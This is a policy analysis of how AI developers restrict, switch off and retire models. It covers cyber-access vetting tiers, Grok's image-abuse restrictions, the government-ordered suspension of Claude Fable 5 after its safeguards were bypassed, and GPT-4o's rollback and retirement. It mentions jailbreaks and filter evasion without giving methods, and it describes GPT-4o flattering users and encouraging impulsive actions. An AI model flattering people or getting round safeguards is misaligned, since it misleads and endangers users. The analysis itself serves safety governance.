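The most developed vetting schemes are in cybersecurity, where a professional security tester and a criminal may type the same request. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, only to members of its Project Glasswing program. Members included launch partners such as Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software.

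Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announces that about 150 more organizations, based in over 15 countries, will join the initial group of roughly 50. Anthropic chose organizations whose software could cause a catastrophe if successfully attacked. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new member had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. By June, the first group had used the model to find more than 10,000 serious security flaws.

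Anthropic picked the members of Glasswing, but security teams can apply to the company's Cyber Verification Program. OpenAI has a similar program, Trusted Access for Cyber. The table lists Anthropic's tiers as of late 2026 and OpenAI's levels as of May 2026.

| Level | Who can get it | What it unlocks | What applicants must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organizations and individuals | Malware analysis, incident response, checking whether flaws are real | Identity or business registration, a description of their work, secure logins |
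| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organizations, up to 75 users each | Authorized break-in tests, writing exploits | Background checks, company-controlled devices, evidence of professional testing work |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organizations, up to 25 users each | Authorized tests of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Authority to test such systems, and work that the tier below blocks |
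| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access | Verified defenders | Finding flaws, malware analysis, checking that patches work | Identity, secure logins |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5-Cyber | Defenders of critical infrastructure, in a limited preview | Authorized break-in tests, trying out exploits under controlled conditions | Stronger verification |

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes the checks on applicants. An individual shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A security firm applying for Red Team Access can qualify with a recognized accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without either needs at least a year of business registration, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government. No tier permits extortion, denial-of-service attacks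 or mass destruction of data.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* mostly keeps its members' customers from using the model directly. A security firm needs separate approval to use its access for clients, who may receive finished reports but may not prompt the model. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model themselves. It also requires most members to let it store their requests so that it can look for misuse. Under an earlier October version of the program, most customers of Amazon's Bedrock service couldn't join through Bedrock because it couldn't yet support human review of automated warnings.

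OpenAI aimed to admit far more people than Glasswing had. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that in April the company planned to expand its scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. It was shifting from restricting what its models could do to verifying who used them.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) uses a published flaw in a common web tool to show how the access levels differ. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses to write a program that exploits the flaw. With Trusted Access, it writes the program but won't run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber carries out the attack on a test server. OpenAI had trained this first version of GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less, with little added skill. A June update was somewhat more capable. According to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable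 version of cyber model* (2026), it reproduced known flaws in 85.6 percent of test cases, compared with 81.8 percent for GPT-5.5.

### From limits at launch to limits after release

These schemes mostly controlled new models or abilities from the start. When Anthropic gave 50 organizations access to Mythos Preview, the public lost nothing because it had never had the model. Restricting a model after release takes away something people already rely on.

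Limiting a dangerous ability to verified users after release looks technically manageable. Anthropic's public Fable and restricted Mythos models still share the same weights, according to the company's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, so a developer with this setup could make the change without retraining anything.

Checking users takes longer. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications in two days and Red Team Access applications in two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team reviews. Suppose a developer has 100,000 customers with a good reason to use an ability, has verified 5,000 of them, and can review 500 applications a day. If it restricts the ability to verified users today, the last of the other 95,000 will wait 190 days.

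The schemes have also been lenient with existing users. Anthropic gave Defense Access users until December 15, 2026, to adopt stronger logins, and it let earlier members keep their access on the same terms. That is reasonable when nothing has gone wrong, but a developer that discovered a serious danger would have to tighten access quickly, starting with existing users.

### The Grok restrictions of January 2026

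The clearest case of narrowing after release involved image editing by Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owns the social network X. Users could ask Grok's public account on X to alter a photo, and it would post the result publicly. In late December 2025, large numbers of users began asking it to undress women and children in photos.

Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok between December 31 and January 8, up from 311,762 in the nine days before. They conservatively estimated that 1.8 million were sexualized images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, which researches online abuse, used a broader definition and estimated that Grok made just over three million sexualized images, including about 23,000 of children. It extrapolated the figure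 for children from 101 images in a sample of 20,000.

X first limited image generation to paying subscribers on January 8. The company held those users' card details, so in theory it could identify anyone who misused the feature (Fortune, 2026). The number of images fell significantly, but TechSpot pointed out that non-paying users could still make images in the separate Grok app, which doesn't post them publicly.

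On January 14, X announced that it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. According to DW, the restriction applied to paying users too. In places where such images are illegal, X also blocked users from generating them through Grok on X.

Tests soon afterwards gave very different results for Grok on X and for Grok's own website and app. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* reports that the share of such images on X had fallen below 10 percent by January 13–14, so part of the improvement came before X announced its second set of limits. But the website and app still produced far more explicit material, including full nudity. Euronews (2026) reports that AI Forensics examined 2,000 user conversations on January 19 and found that an "overwhelming" majority showed nudity or sexual activity.

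The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* describes a test in which nine Reuters reporters gave the chatbot clothed photos of themselves and each other and told it that the people pictured hadn't consented. Grok produced sexualized images for 45 of 55 prompts (82 percent) in mid-January and 29 of 43 (67 percent) in late January. With so few prompts, the drop could be due to chance. One of the successful requests came from a reporter in London, though X hadn't said which countries its regional block covered.

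The restrictions reduced what Grok posted publicly, which mattered because public posting had made the abuse so visible and humiliating. But xAI left open other routes to the same kind of image, all of which it controlled. When Reuters gave identical or near-identical prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama, all three refused every one. xAI could probably have achieved more by making Grok refuse such requests everywhere than by charging for the feature on X.

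IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* cites researchers who told WIRED that filters added to Grok since January appeared to have reduced the undressing of real people. Users could still get explicit videos of apparently synthetic women by describing what they wanted indirectly.

Regulators moved more slowly than X did. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation on January 12, and its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) still listed the case as open in October. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that Ofcom had found some users could see pornography on X without verifying their age, and that X then fixed the problem. The European Commission was also still investigating in December. Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital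 Services Act* (2026) found that Grok comes in three variants and that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed it. A company will have trouble restricting all the ways people reach a model if it hasn't listed them.

### When a restriction becomes a withdrawal

To restrict certain users, a developer must be able to tell them apart from everyone else. If it can't, it must either leave the model open to them or close it to everyone. The export order on Claude Fable 5 restricted access by nationality, which neither an internet address nor a payment card reveals, and Anthropic shut the model off for all users.

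Even well-chosen users' accounts can be hacked, so limiting access to them may not prevent misuse. In one of the fictional cases from O'Brien and colleagues, somebody leaks the weights of a powerful model, and attackers use it to write jailbreaks for a different company's hosted model. The second company can't patch its filters fast enough, and its model gives out dangerous information, including a method for making airborne rabies. The company considers keeping the service open for customers it has already approved, but withdraws its model completely because attackers could use the leaked model to hack into those customers' accounts.

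How many malicious users a developer can afford to miss depends on how much harm each could do. Suppose a model has 20 malicious users and an identity check keeps out 95 percent of them. On average, one gets through. If the danger is spam, the check has nearly solved the problem. But if one person with the model could start an epidemic, the developer can't rely on the check alone and must add another safeguard or withdraw the model entirely.

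### The cost to defenders

Restrictions on models' hacking abilities heavily affect the people who protect computer systems. Anthropic planned to keep blocking high-risk dual-use requests to Fable 5, including those from professional testers, until it had better ways to limit access to "known good actors". Its verification program began offering Mythos models in October 2026, six months after the first Glasswing partners received one.

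In June, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Project Glasswing had roughly 200 members, at most about 0.1% of that number. Some defenders may never qualify. Anthropic considers whether a government could force an applicant to hand over its access, so a hospital's security team could be refused because of the country it works in. Anthropic is also more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes how such decisions give AI companies power over competition among security firms, which now depends partly on access to models.

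Those numbers understate the case for a small group, at least for a few months. Glasswing's members maintain software that many other organizations use, so their fixes also protect people who never use the model. Anthropic also found that checking and repairing flaws had become the bottleneck, and giving more people a tool for finding flaws doesn't relieve it. But Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of similar ability within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. Defenders who had been waiting for access would then face attackers using those other models.

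Offering a restricted model inside a narrower product can preserve some of its benefits for legitimate users. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced that business customers could run Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, a tool that scans a customer's code and suggests fixes. These customers get much of the defensive benefit without open-ended use of the model. An attacker could still try to scan code taken from someone else, so the developer needs to know whose code it is.

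A defender who loses access to a model can be worse off than one who never had it. A security team that has built its incident response around a model may lose access during an attack, when it has no time to apply for verification. Developers can avoid some of that harm by verifying hospitals, utilities and security firms before restricting access.

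## Switching off a hosted model

A developer can switch off a hosted model for everyone if patching it or limiting who uses it can't make it safe enough. The machines that run the model stop answering requests, but the weights remain intact and the developer can restart the model later. The hard part is dealing with the people and software that are relying on the model when it is switched off.

### What happens to requests, sessions and agents

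Every request a program sends to a hosted model includes the model's name. The developer's system checks the name and the customer's permission to use that model, then passes the request to machines that have the weights loaded. If staff remove the name or the permission, the request fails. If they attach the name to a different model, that model answers the request instead.

A failed request returns an error code. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) shows a typical one, a 404 with a message that the model "does not exist". Programs often resend failed requests automatically because many faults last only seconds. Resending doesn't help if the developer has withdrawn the model, so a product keeps working only if its makers have programmed it to switch to another model.

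Rerouting requests to another model keeps products running but can change how they behave. The replacement may respond differently to the same instructions or make mistakes the first model didn't, and a company that tested its product on the first model may not notice. People using a chat app usually lose less, because the app saves the conversation as text and another model can continue it.

A shutdown disrupts agents more because a single job may need hundreds of requests. Suppose an agent is updating 300 files in a company's software and the model is switched off after 180. The other 120 files still follow the old design, and the software may not run. If the agent saved a record of its progress, another model can finish the job. Otherwise, a programmer has to work out where it stopped. AWS (2026) advertised Fable 5 as able to work for extended periods without intervention, and a shutdown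 is most likely to interrupt long jobs like these.

A developer could reduce the disruption of switching off a model by refusing new jobs and letting current ones finish. But an attacker's agent could also finish its current job, so this approach makes sense only when the shutdown can safely be delayed by a few hours.

Partners that run the model themselves, as Amazon does on Bedrock, also have to cut off access. If a company only forwards its customers' requests to the developer, those requests will fail.

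### The order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026, and gave Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of approved organizations the same day. Amazon researchers soon got past Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic about it.

The finding reached the government partly by chance. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on June 11 during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to speak to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did that day. Jassy also told Bessent he was concerned about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those made by Anthropic's competitors. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called senior officials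 that evening or the next morning.

Accounts of Friday, June 12, differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the company was told in a 1 p.m. Eastern call to take both models down within 90 minutes because of a "national security threat", and was given no further details. Herrera and Nolan report that officials demanded that Anthropic fix the jailbreak or remove the models. Ninety minutes was far too short to train and test a new classifier, but it might have been enough to send all security questions to an older model if Anthropic had prepared for that.

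The export-control order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a license before providing either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to the text in News Times (2026). He threatened criminal and civil penalties for violations.

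Because the order also covered foreign citizens inside the United States, Anthropic couldn't comply just by blocking users abroad. The order took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to check nationality, so it cut off everyone. It also switched off Mythos 5. Anthropic knew which organizations had that model, but it would have needed to know which of their employees were foreign citizens.

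At 8:50 p.m., about three and a half hours after the order arrived, Anthropic posted a notice that it had suspended both models, according to a copy in IsDown's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026). At 9:26 p.m., AWS told customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access "for all users in all regions", according to a notice preserved in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). Axios reports that users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

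### What customers lost

Anthropic appears to have rerouted some requests and returned errors for others. Claude Marketplaces, a website for Claude users, reported that new sessions went to the user's default model or to Claude Opus 4.8, while programs that requested Fable 5 by name received errors. Programs that depended on Fable 5 stopped working unless they had a fallback.

Companies that had built Fable 5 into their own products lost it too. GitHub (2026) suspended it throughout Copilot, its coding assistant, including in several code editors, on the web and in phone apps. The other Claude models in Copilot kept working. Netlify, which hosts websites, reported early on Saturday that requests to Fable 5 through its AI service were failing, according to Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026). Netlify marked the incident as resolved on Monday, although Fable 5 stayed offline for another two weeks.

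The fallback model may also have had problems. IsDown lists "elevated errors" on Opus 4.8 starting 73 minutes after Anthropic's suspension notice. Users switching from Fable 5 could have overloaded it, but no cause is listed, and Opus 4.8 had also had errors earlier that week. Still, a developer that plans to rely on a fallback needs enough spare computing capacity for the extra traffic.

Anthropic said it was recalling a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". That is probably the number who could have used Fable 5, since few can have come to depend on it in three days. GitHub was still rolling it out gradually, and its business customers couldn't use it until an administrator turned it on. The recall would have been much more disruptive for a company that had run its customer service on Fable 5 for a year.

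### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

The government didn't publish its order, and its reasons came out bit by bit. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story in Dawn, reports that Lutnick's letter cited the risk that foreign military intelligence users could deploy the models. Fortune (2026) relays a report that officials suspected Chinese access to Mythos. It was unclear what evidence they had, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised the matter with the company.

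In Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), an official gave a different reason, saying the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks. On that view, repairing the safeguards would not have been enough.

Other officials mainly blamed Anthropic's behavior. One said in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) that the company knew a jailbreak was possible and released the model anyway. A source familiar with the administration's thinking said Anthropic had at first refused to act on Amazon's report. A senior White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. People close to Anthropic replied that the government had explicitly approved Fable 5's release and that the company never refused to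 fix anything.

Anthropic and the administration already distrusted each other. Weeks earlier, officials had considered export controls after Anthropic gave Mythos access to a South Korean telecommunications company suspected by officials of having ties to China. Duncan (2026), in *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions*, reports that Anthropic cut off the company and the administration held back. Closing one account was enough that time because the concern was about a single customer.

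Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, defended the order at a House hearing in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he testified that it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks of the model spreading. He said that other departments had not formally reviewed the order and did not need to. Without seeing the evaluation, outsiders can't tell how dangerous officials thought the jailbreak was, or how much their frustration with the company influenced the order.

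Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but said it should do so through a fair and transparent process set out in law. The company said the jailbreak was narrow and the flaws it revealed were minor and already known. It warned that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially stop companies from releasing new advanced models. Anthropic had shown Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders would ask.

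Anthropic had a commercial reason to play down the jailbreak. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported it in an open letter, though many of them presumably wanted the model back for their own work. But the government never publicly showed that anyone had used the jailbreak to cause harm.

Anthropic knew before launch that the underlying model was exceptionally good at hacking, so it put strong safeguards on the public version. The new information was that Amazon had bypassed a safeguard, and the government, not Anthropic, decided that this justified controls. The suspension was therefore not a case of a developer discovering that its released model had crossed a capability threshold.

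### The return in stages

Mythos 5 came back first, although it had fewer safeguards. On June 26, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore it for a list of approved organizations. Fatimah (2026), in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*, puts the number at more than 100 companies and institutions. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the permission also covered foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic. This solved the practical problem with the first order, because Anthropic can tell which organization's account a person is using but not the person's nationality.

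Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, after Anthropic had trained a new classifier. Anthropic had also agreed to a set of security commitments, according to Stanciuc's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (2026). Fox Business reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that it wasn't immediately clear which changes had persuaded officials.

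Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on July 1, about 18 days after the company switched it off. Anthropic had said its cloud partners would follow. Classmethod, a Japanese cloud consultancy, found the model already working on Bedrock at 2:50 a.m. Eastern time that day, but only through one of the three routes it tried. The other two returned errors, one of them about the customer's data storage setting. The partner platforms had to restore each route to the model, and customers needed the right settings before their requests would work.

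### The two reversals of GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because the updated model flattered people too much. The update, which had reached all users by April 25, made the model praise bad ideas and agree with almost anything. OpenAI later acknowledged that the model had also validated people's doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

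OpenAI traced the problem partly to a change in training that gave more weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, since people tend to approve of answers that flatter them. Its standard tests and a small user trial had gone well. Some expert testers had felt something was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and went ahead with the release.

On the night of April 27, OpenAI changed the standing instructions that GPT-4o receives with each conversation, which quickly reduced the flattery. The next day, it began replacing the update with the previous version while ChatGPT stayed available. This took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems.

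Rolling back an update is the least disruptive way to withdraw a model. It worked here because the update had introduced the excessive flattery, so the previous version was a safe fallback.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on August 7, 2025, when it launched GPT-5 as its replacement. Other companies could still use GPT-4o through the API, but ChatGPT users had no warning, and many protested. Some preferred GPT-4o's writing, while others had come to think of it as a friend. Within about a day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring it back for paying subscribers, and within a week they could select it again. He called the sudden removal a mistake and promised plenty of notice if OpenAI ever retired the model.

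OpenAI announced in late January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT in about two weeks. It retired the model on February 13, along with GPT-5 and GPT-4.1, according to Kim (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Drops Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5*. OpenAI justified the decision by noting that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. Because ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, that could have been several hundred thousand people.

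### Speed, cost and attachment

| | GPT-4o update, April 2025 | GPT-4o in ChatGPT, August 2025 | Fable 5, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason | Excessive flattery | Launch of GPT-5 | Government order over a bypassed safeguard |
| Time in use beforehand | About 3 days | Almost 15 months | 3 days |
| Time needed to remove it | About 24 hours | Removed as GPT-5 launched | Under 5 hours from the order |
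| What users got instead | The previous version | GPT-5 | Opus 4.8 in new sessions; errors in programs |
| Return | None | Within a week, for paying users | After about 18 days |

A developer can switch off a hosted model within hours, even when partners have to help. Loading an older version and moving everyone to it can take longer, as it did in the April rollback. In an emergency, a developer could switch the model off first and arrange a replacement afterwards, though customers without a fallback would have no model to use in the meantime.

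These cases provide much less evidence about the harm a sudden withdrawal can do, because none of the developers abruptly withdrew a model that other companies had relied on for months. Fable 5, like Microsoft's Tay and Meta's Galactica, had not been out long enough for many people to depend on it. GPT-4o had been in use for more than a year, but OpenAI kept it available to businesses through the API.

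The Fable 5 suspension also damaged confidence in models that stayed online. Duncan says the order shook trust around the world in the reliability of leading American AI systems. A bank in Germany may hesitate to build its software on a model if a US official can cut off its access on a Friday evening, even for good reasons. But customers might also lose trust in a developer that kept a dangerous model running.

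Users' attachment to a model can make it harder to withdraw for safety reasons. In 2025, several families sued OpenAI, alleging that conversations with GPT-4o had contributed to relatives' suicides. OpenAI disputed the claims that reached court. The complaints centered partly on the model's warmth and agreeableness, the same traits that led some people to protest its removal. If a developer has to withdraw such a model for safety reasons, the users who object most strongly may include those most at risk. The developer would need to explain the decision and offer those users support, and it should not bring the model back because of protests alone.

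### No known withdrawal over a developer's own finding

As of early December 2026, no developer is publicly known to have withdrawn a released model because its own tests found a dangerous capability. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before release, Microsoft pulled Tay and Meta pulled Galactica over offensive or false answers, and xAI restricted Grok after users had publicly abused it.

One reason may be that developers add safeguards before they are sure they need them, as Anthropic did with its ASL-3 protections in May 2025. If a later test had confirmed the danger, Anthropic might not have needed to withdraw the model, because the safeguards would already have been in place. Developers also have little reason to look for grounds to shut down a profitable product, and the current frameworks from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI don't require them to withdraw a model.

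A developer may also have done this without telling anyone. It could replace one version of a model with another under the same name, or bring forward a planned retirement and describe it as routine. Customers would see only that a newer model had replaced an old one.

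## Contracts, cloud partners and retirement schedules

Developers regularly retire old models, partly to free computing capacity for new ones, and businesses plan around the notice they get. A withdrawal for safety reasons may give businesses a few hours to make a change they would normally have months to prepare for. The developer may also depend on a cloud company to carry out the withdrawal, or on a customer who runs the model on its own premises.

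### Notice before a routine retirement

The scheduled retirement of a model is called deprecation. The developer announces an end date and recommends a replacement, and the old model keeps working until then. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* sets a minimum of 60 days' notice for publicly released models. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice for its main models and three for specialized versions. It may retire preview models with about two weeks' notice and advises businesses not to rely on them for critical work.

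Cloud companies set their own retirement schedules. Under AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, models that launched on Bedrock before September 7, 2026 stay available for at least 12 months, usually with six months' notice before the end. For newer models, AWS's *Model lifecycle* sets a notice period of either six months or 45 days. Microsoft normally retires a model from Foundry, its AI service, 18 months after launch and notifies customers at least 60 days beforehand.

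| Service | Usual lifetime or notice | Stated exception for safety | What happens on the end date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's API | At least 60 days' notice | None in the schedule | Requests fail |
| OpenAI's API | 6 months, 3 months or about 2 weeks | Safety or compliance concerns | Requests fail |
| Amazon Bedrock, older models | At least 12 months of service, usually 6 months' notice | None in the schedule | Requests fail |
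| Amazon Bedrock, newer models | 6 months' or 45 days' notice | OpenAI's exception applies to GPT-6.1 Sol | Requests fail |
| Microsoft Foundry | Usually 18 months of service, at least 60 days' notice | Emergency retirement for security or compliance problems | Standard customers usually move to a replacement; those with reserved capacity must switch themselves |

Companies sometimes give less notice than these policies suggest. On October 14, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 from its API on January 14, three months later. A poster on OpenAI's community forum complained that this was "without required notice". AWS lists several old Claude models that it removed from some regions only about five weeks after giving notice, although its general policy for them is six months' notice.

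These schedules also don't protect against emergency withdrawals. Anthropic lists Claude Fable 5 for retirement no sooner than June 9, 2027, a year after its launch, but the government's export order took it offline after three days.

### What contracts allow in an emergency

Standard contracts let developers cut off customers quickly, but they are mostly written for cases where a customer misbehaves or a law forbids the service. They are less clear about what happens when a developer discovers that its own model is dangerous.

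*Unilateral Suspension Right*, from the terms-tracking service ConductAtlas, quotes Anthropic's suspension clause as it stood in May 2026. Anthropic could suspend access if it reasonably believed there was a risk to its services or an attack on them, if a customer broke its rules, or if the law prohibited it from providing the service. It could also suspend access if the service became materially more expensive to provide or a vendor cut off something it needed. The condition about the law fits the June export order well. But a model that can help someone make a biological weapon is mainly a risk to the public, so Anthropic would have to argue that it was also a risk to the service.

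OpenAI's business agreement of May 2025 had a similar gap. It let OpenAI suspend access without notice where reasonably necessary to stop a "Security Emergency", defined as use by the customer or its users that could reasonably lead to harm, a security risk or legal liability. If OpenAI's tests had found that a model could help a novice grow a virus, this clause would not clearly have let OpenAI suspend a customer who used the model only to summarize invoices.

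The 2025 agreement also allowed OpenAI to update its services. If an update materially reduced what the service could do, the customer could end the contract with 30 days' notice. According to ConductAtlas, a new version of the agreement took effect in January 2026. OpenAI's current deprecation policy also allows faster retirement for safety reasons, so its contracts probably wouldn't prevent an emergency withdrawal. But large customers may have negotiated different terms, since a customer's order form took precedence over the standard text under the 2025 agreement.

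Customers bear most of the loss when a model is withdrawn. Suppose a company paid OpenAI $2 million over the past year and lost $10 million when a model became unavailable. Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement, the company could usually recover no more than $2 million, even if OpenAI had broken the contract, and usually couldn't claim lost profits. OpenAI also owed nothing for failures caused by government action beyond its control. ConductAtlas describes a similar cap of 12 months' fees in Anthropic's terms, and Anthropic's suspension clause excluded any liability for the consequences of a suspension.

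A developer may still choose to refund customers. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Fable 5 Refund Window Closes June 20* (2026) reports that Anthropic offered refunds after the Fable 5 suspension. The deadline fell ten days before the government lifted its controls, so customers had to decide without knowing when the model would return. A refund covers only what the customer paid for the model, which may be far less than the cost of rebuilding a product around another one.

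Guarantees of reliable service can also put pressure on a developer. If a contract promises 99.9 percent availability for a particular model, it allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month, and an 18-day suspension would far exceed that. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that such guarantees include an exception for serious safety incidents, so that a developer doesn't feel pressure to restore a dangerous model to avoid paying compensation.

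The limits on liability help safety in one respect, because a developer that withdraws a dangerous model faces little risk of being sued by its customers. But customers who can't recover their losses have more reason to oppose a withdrawal and to mistrust a supplier that can suspend them at will. Tom's Hardware reported that a company with more than 60 accounts lost access to Claude in April 2026 without explanation, apparently because an automated system had flagged it by mistake. The company could appeal only through an online form. A business that has been through this may doubt that the next suspension is justified.

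### Who can stop each copy in the cloud

Whoever operates a model usually sets its retirement date. Anthropic sets the dates for its API, Claude Platform on AWS, Microsoft Foundry and one Claude service on Google Cloud. Google manages a second Claude service and sets the dates for it, as Amazon does for Bedrock. Two customers who use the same Claude model through Google may therefore lose it at different times.

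Cloud partners can keep offering a model long after its developer retires it. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 from its API on November 30, 2026, but AWS plans to keep it on Bedrock until April 8, 2027. Anthropic removed Claude 3 Sonnet from its API in July 2025, but AWS still had it scheduled to run in its Canadian region until November 27, 2026, 16 months later.

The extra months help customers who need more time in a routine retirement, but they also give attackers more time if the model is dangerous. The Fable 5 suspension showed that Amazon can cut off a model within hours when a developer asks and the government has issued an order. It is less certain how quickly a partner would act if the developer alone thought a model was dangerous and thousands of the partner's customers were using it.

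Amazon's AWS schedule for GPT-6.1 Sol follows OpenAI's terms, including the exceptions for safety and compliance, and sets no separate minimum period on Bedrock. This removes one possible source of disagreement if OpenAI has to retire the model early, because Amazon hasn't promised to keep it available for longer. The schedule doesn't specify how many hours Amazon would have to carry out an emergency withdrawal.

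A partner may also retire a model before its developer does. Microsoft retired the August 2024 version of GPT-4o from its standard service in March 2026, while OpenAI planned to keep it in its own API until January 2027. But Microsoft lets customers keep running their fine-tuned versions of that model until October 2027, whereas OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned models in its API on the same date as the model they came from. Fine-tuned versions generally keep the abilities of the original, so a safety withdrawal has to include them.

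Some customers can keep using a retired model through a private arrangement. OpenAI may sell dedicated computing capacity to a customer that wants to continue after the public shutdown, and AWS allows similar deals between a customer and a model's developer. These arrangements are another reason a developer can't assume a retired model has stopped running. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to keep a record of who can use each model and by what route, who holds a full copy, and where it runs.

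### Installations the developer can't reach

A developer can only ask a customer with a disconnected installation to switch off a model. A contract could require the customer to do this within, say, 24 hours and confirm it in writing. The developer could sue a customer that refused, but a lawsuit would take far longer than that.

A developer could also build in an expiry date. The installation might need a new digital key every 30 days, which the customer would bring in on a storage device, and the model would stop if the developer withheld the key. This would limit a dangerous model to about a month of further use. But it would also give the developer the kind of outside control that worries military customers, and a customer with full control of the machines might be able to remove the check.

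Government systems may have fewer alternatives ready. Microsoft typically offers only one version of a model at a time in its government clouds, with a 30-day overlap when a new version arrives. Outside those 30 days, a government office that loses its version can't go back to the previous one and may have to move to a different model that it has never tested for the same work.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic gives a rough idea of how long such a change can take. In February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products but gave the Defense Department and similar agencies six months to phase them out. The administration allowed this long even though it considered Anthropic a security risk and presumably wanted its models gone quickly. On classified networks, a replacement would probably need government approval before staff could use it.

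The six-month deadline doesn't show how much work was involved. The dispute also went to court, which makes it harder to separate technical delays from legal ones. The customer, not Anthropic, gave the order. If Anthropic had found a dangerous fault in the model, the Pentagon could have stopped using it the same day, provided it was willing to do without the model. It needed the extra time mainly to keep its operations running while it replaced the model.

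### Why customers stay with one version

Businesses often build a product around a particular version of a model, identified by a date in its name. They write instructions that suit that version, design other software to read its output and check its answers. A newer version may be better on average but worse at the task a business needs.

Customers on OpenAI's community forum made this complaint repeatedly in 2026. One asked OpenAI to keep GPT-4.1 until it had "a Genuine Behavioral Replacement". Another feared that losing an image model would spoil the look of a game. Individual users can have the same problem. OpenAI (2026) said it restored GPT-4o to ChatGPT in 2025 partly because some subscribers needed more time to move their work to another model.

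Private DevOps (2026) warns that a new model may differ in speed, in the requests it refuses and in how it formats answers, without producing any error messages. A company may not notice for weeks, until customers complain.

Most of the cost of testing a replacement model is people's time. If a hospital group tested a new model on 2,000 past cases and a clinician needed three minutes to review each answer, the review would take 100 hours. Repeating this for 40 products that use the model would take 4,000 hours. Ten clinicians each spending 30 hours a week would finish in about 13 weeks, and they would have to redo some of the reviews whenever engineers changed the model's instructions to fix a problem.

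Thirteen weeks is longer than the 60 days' notice Anthropic gives. Microsoft usually makes a replacement available for testing about 90 days before the old model retires, but customers with reserved capacity may get it in their region only about 30 days before. The hospital group would have to hire more reviewers, test fewer cases or start with its most important products.

Even a careful test can miss rare mistakes. Suppose the new model leaves a drug off a patient's medication list once in every 1,000 cases. A test of 2,000 cases would have about a 14 percent chance of missing the mistake entirely. If the hospital group then used the model to process 5,000 lists a day, about five would be incomplete. The old model made mistakes too, but staff may have learned what they were and where to look for them.

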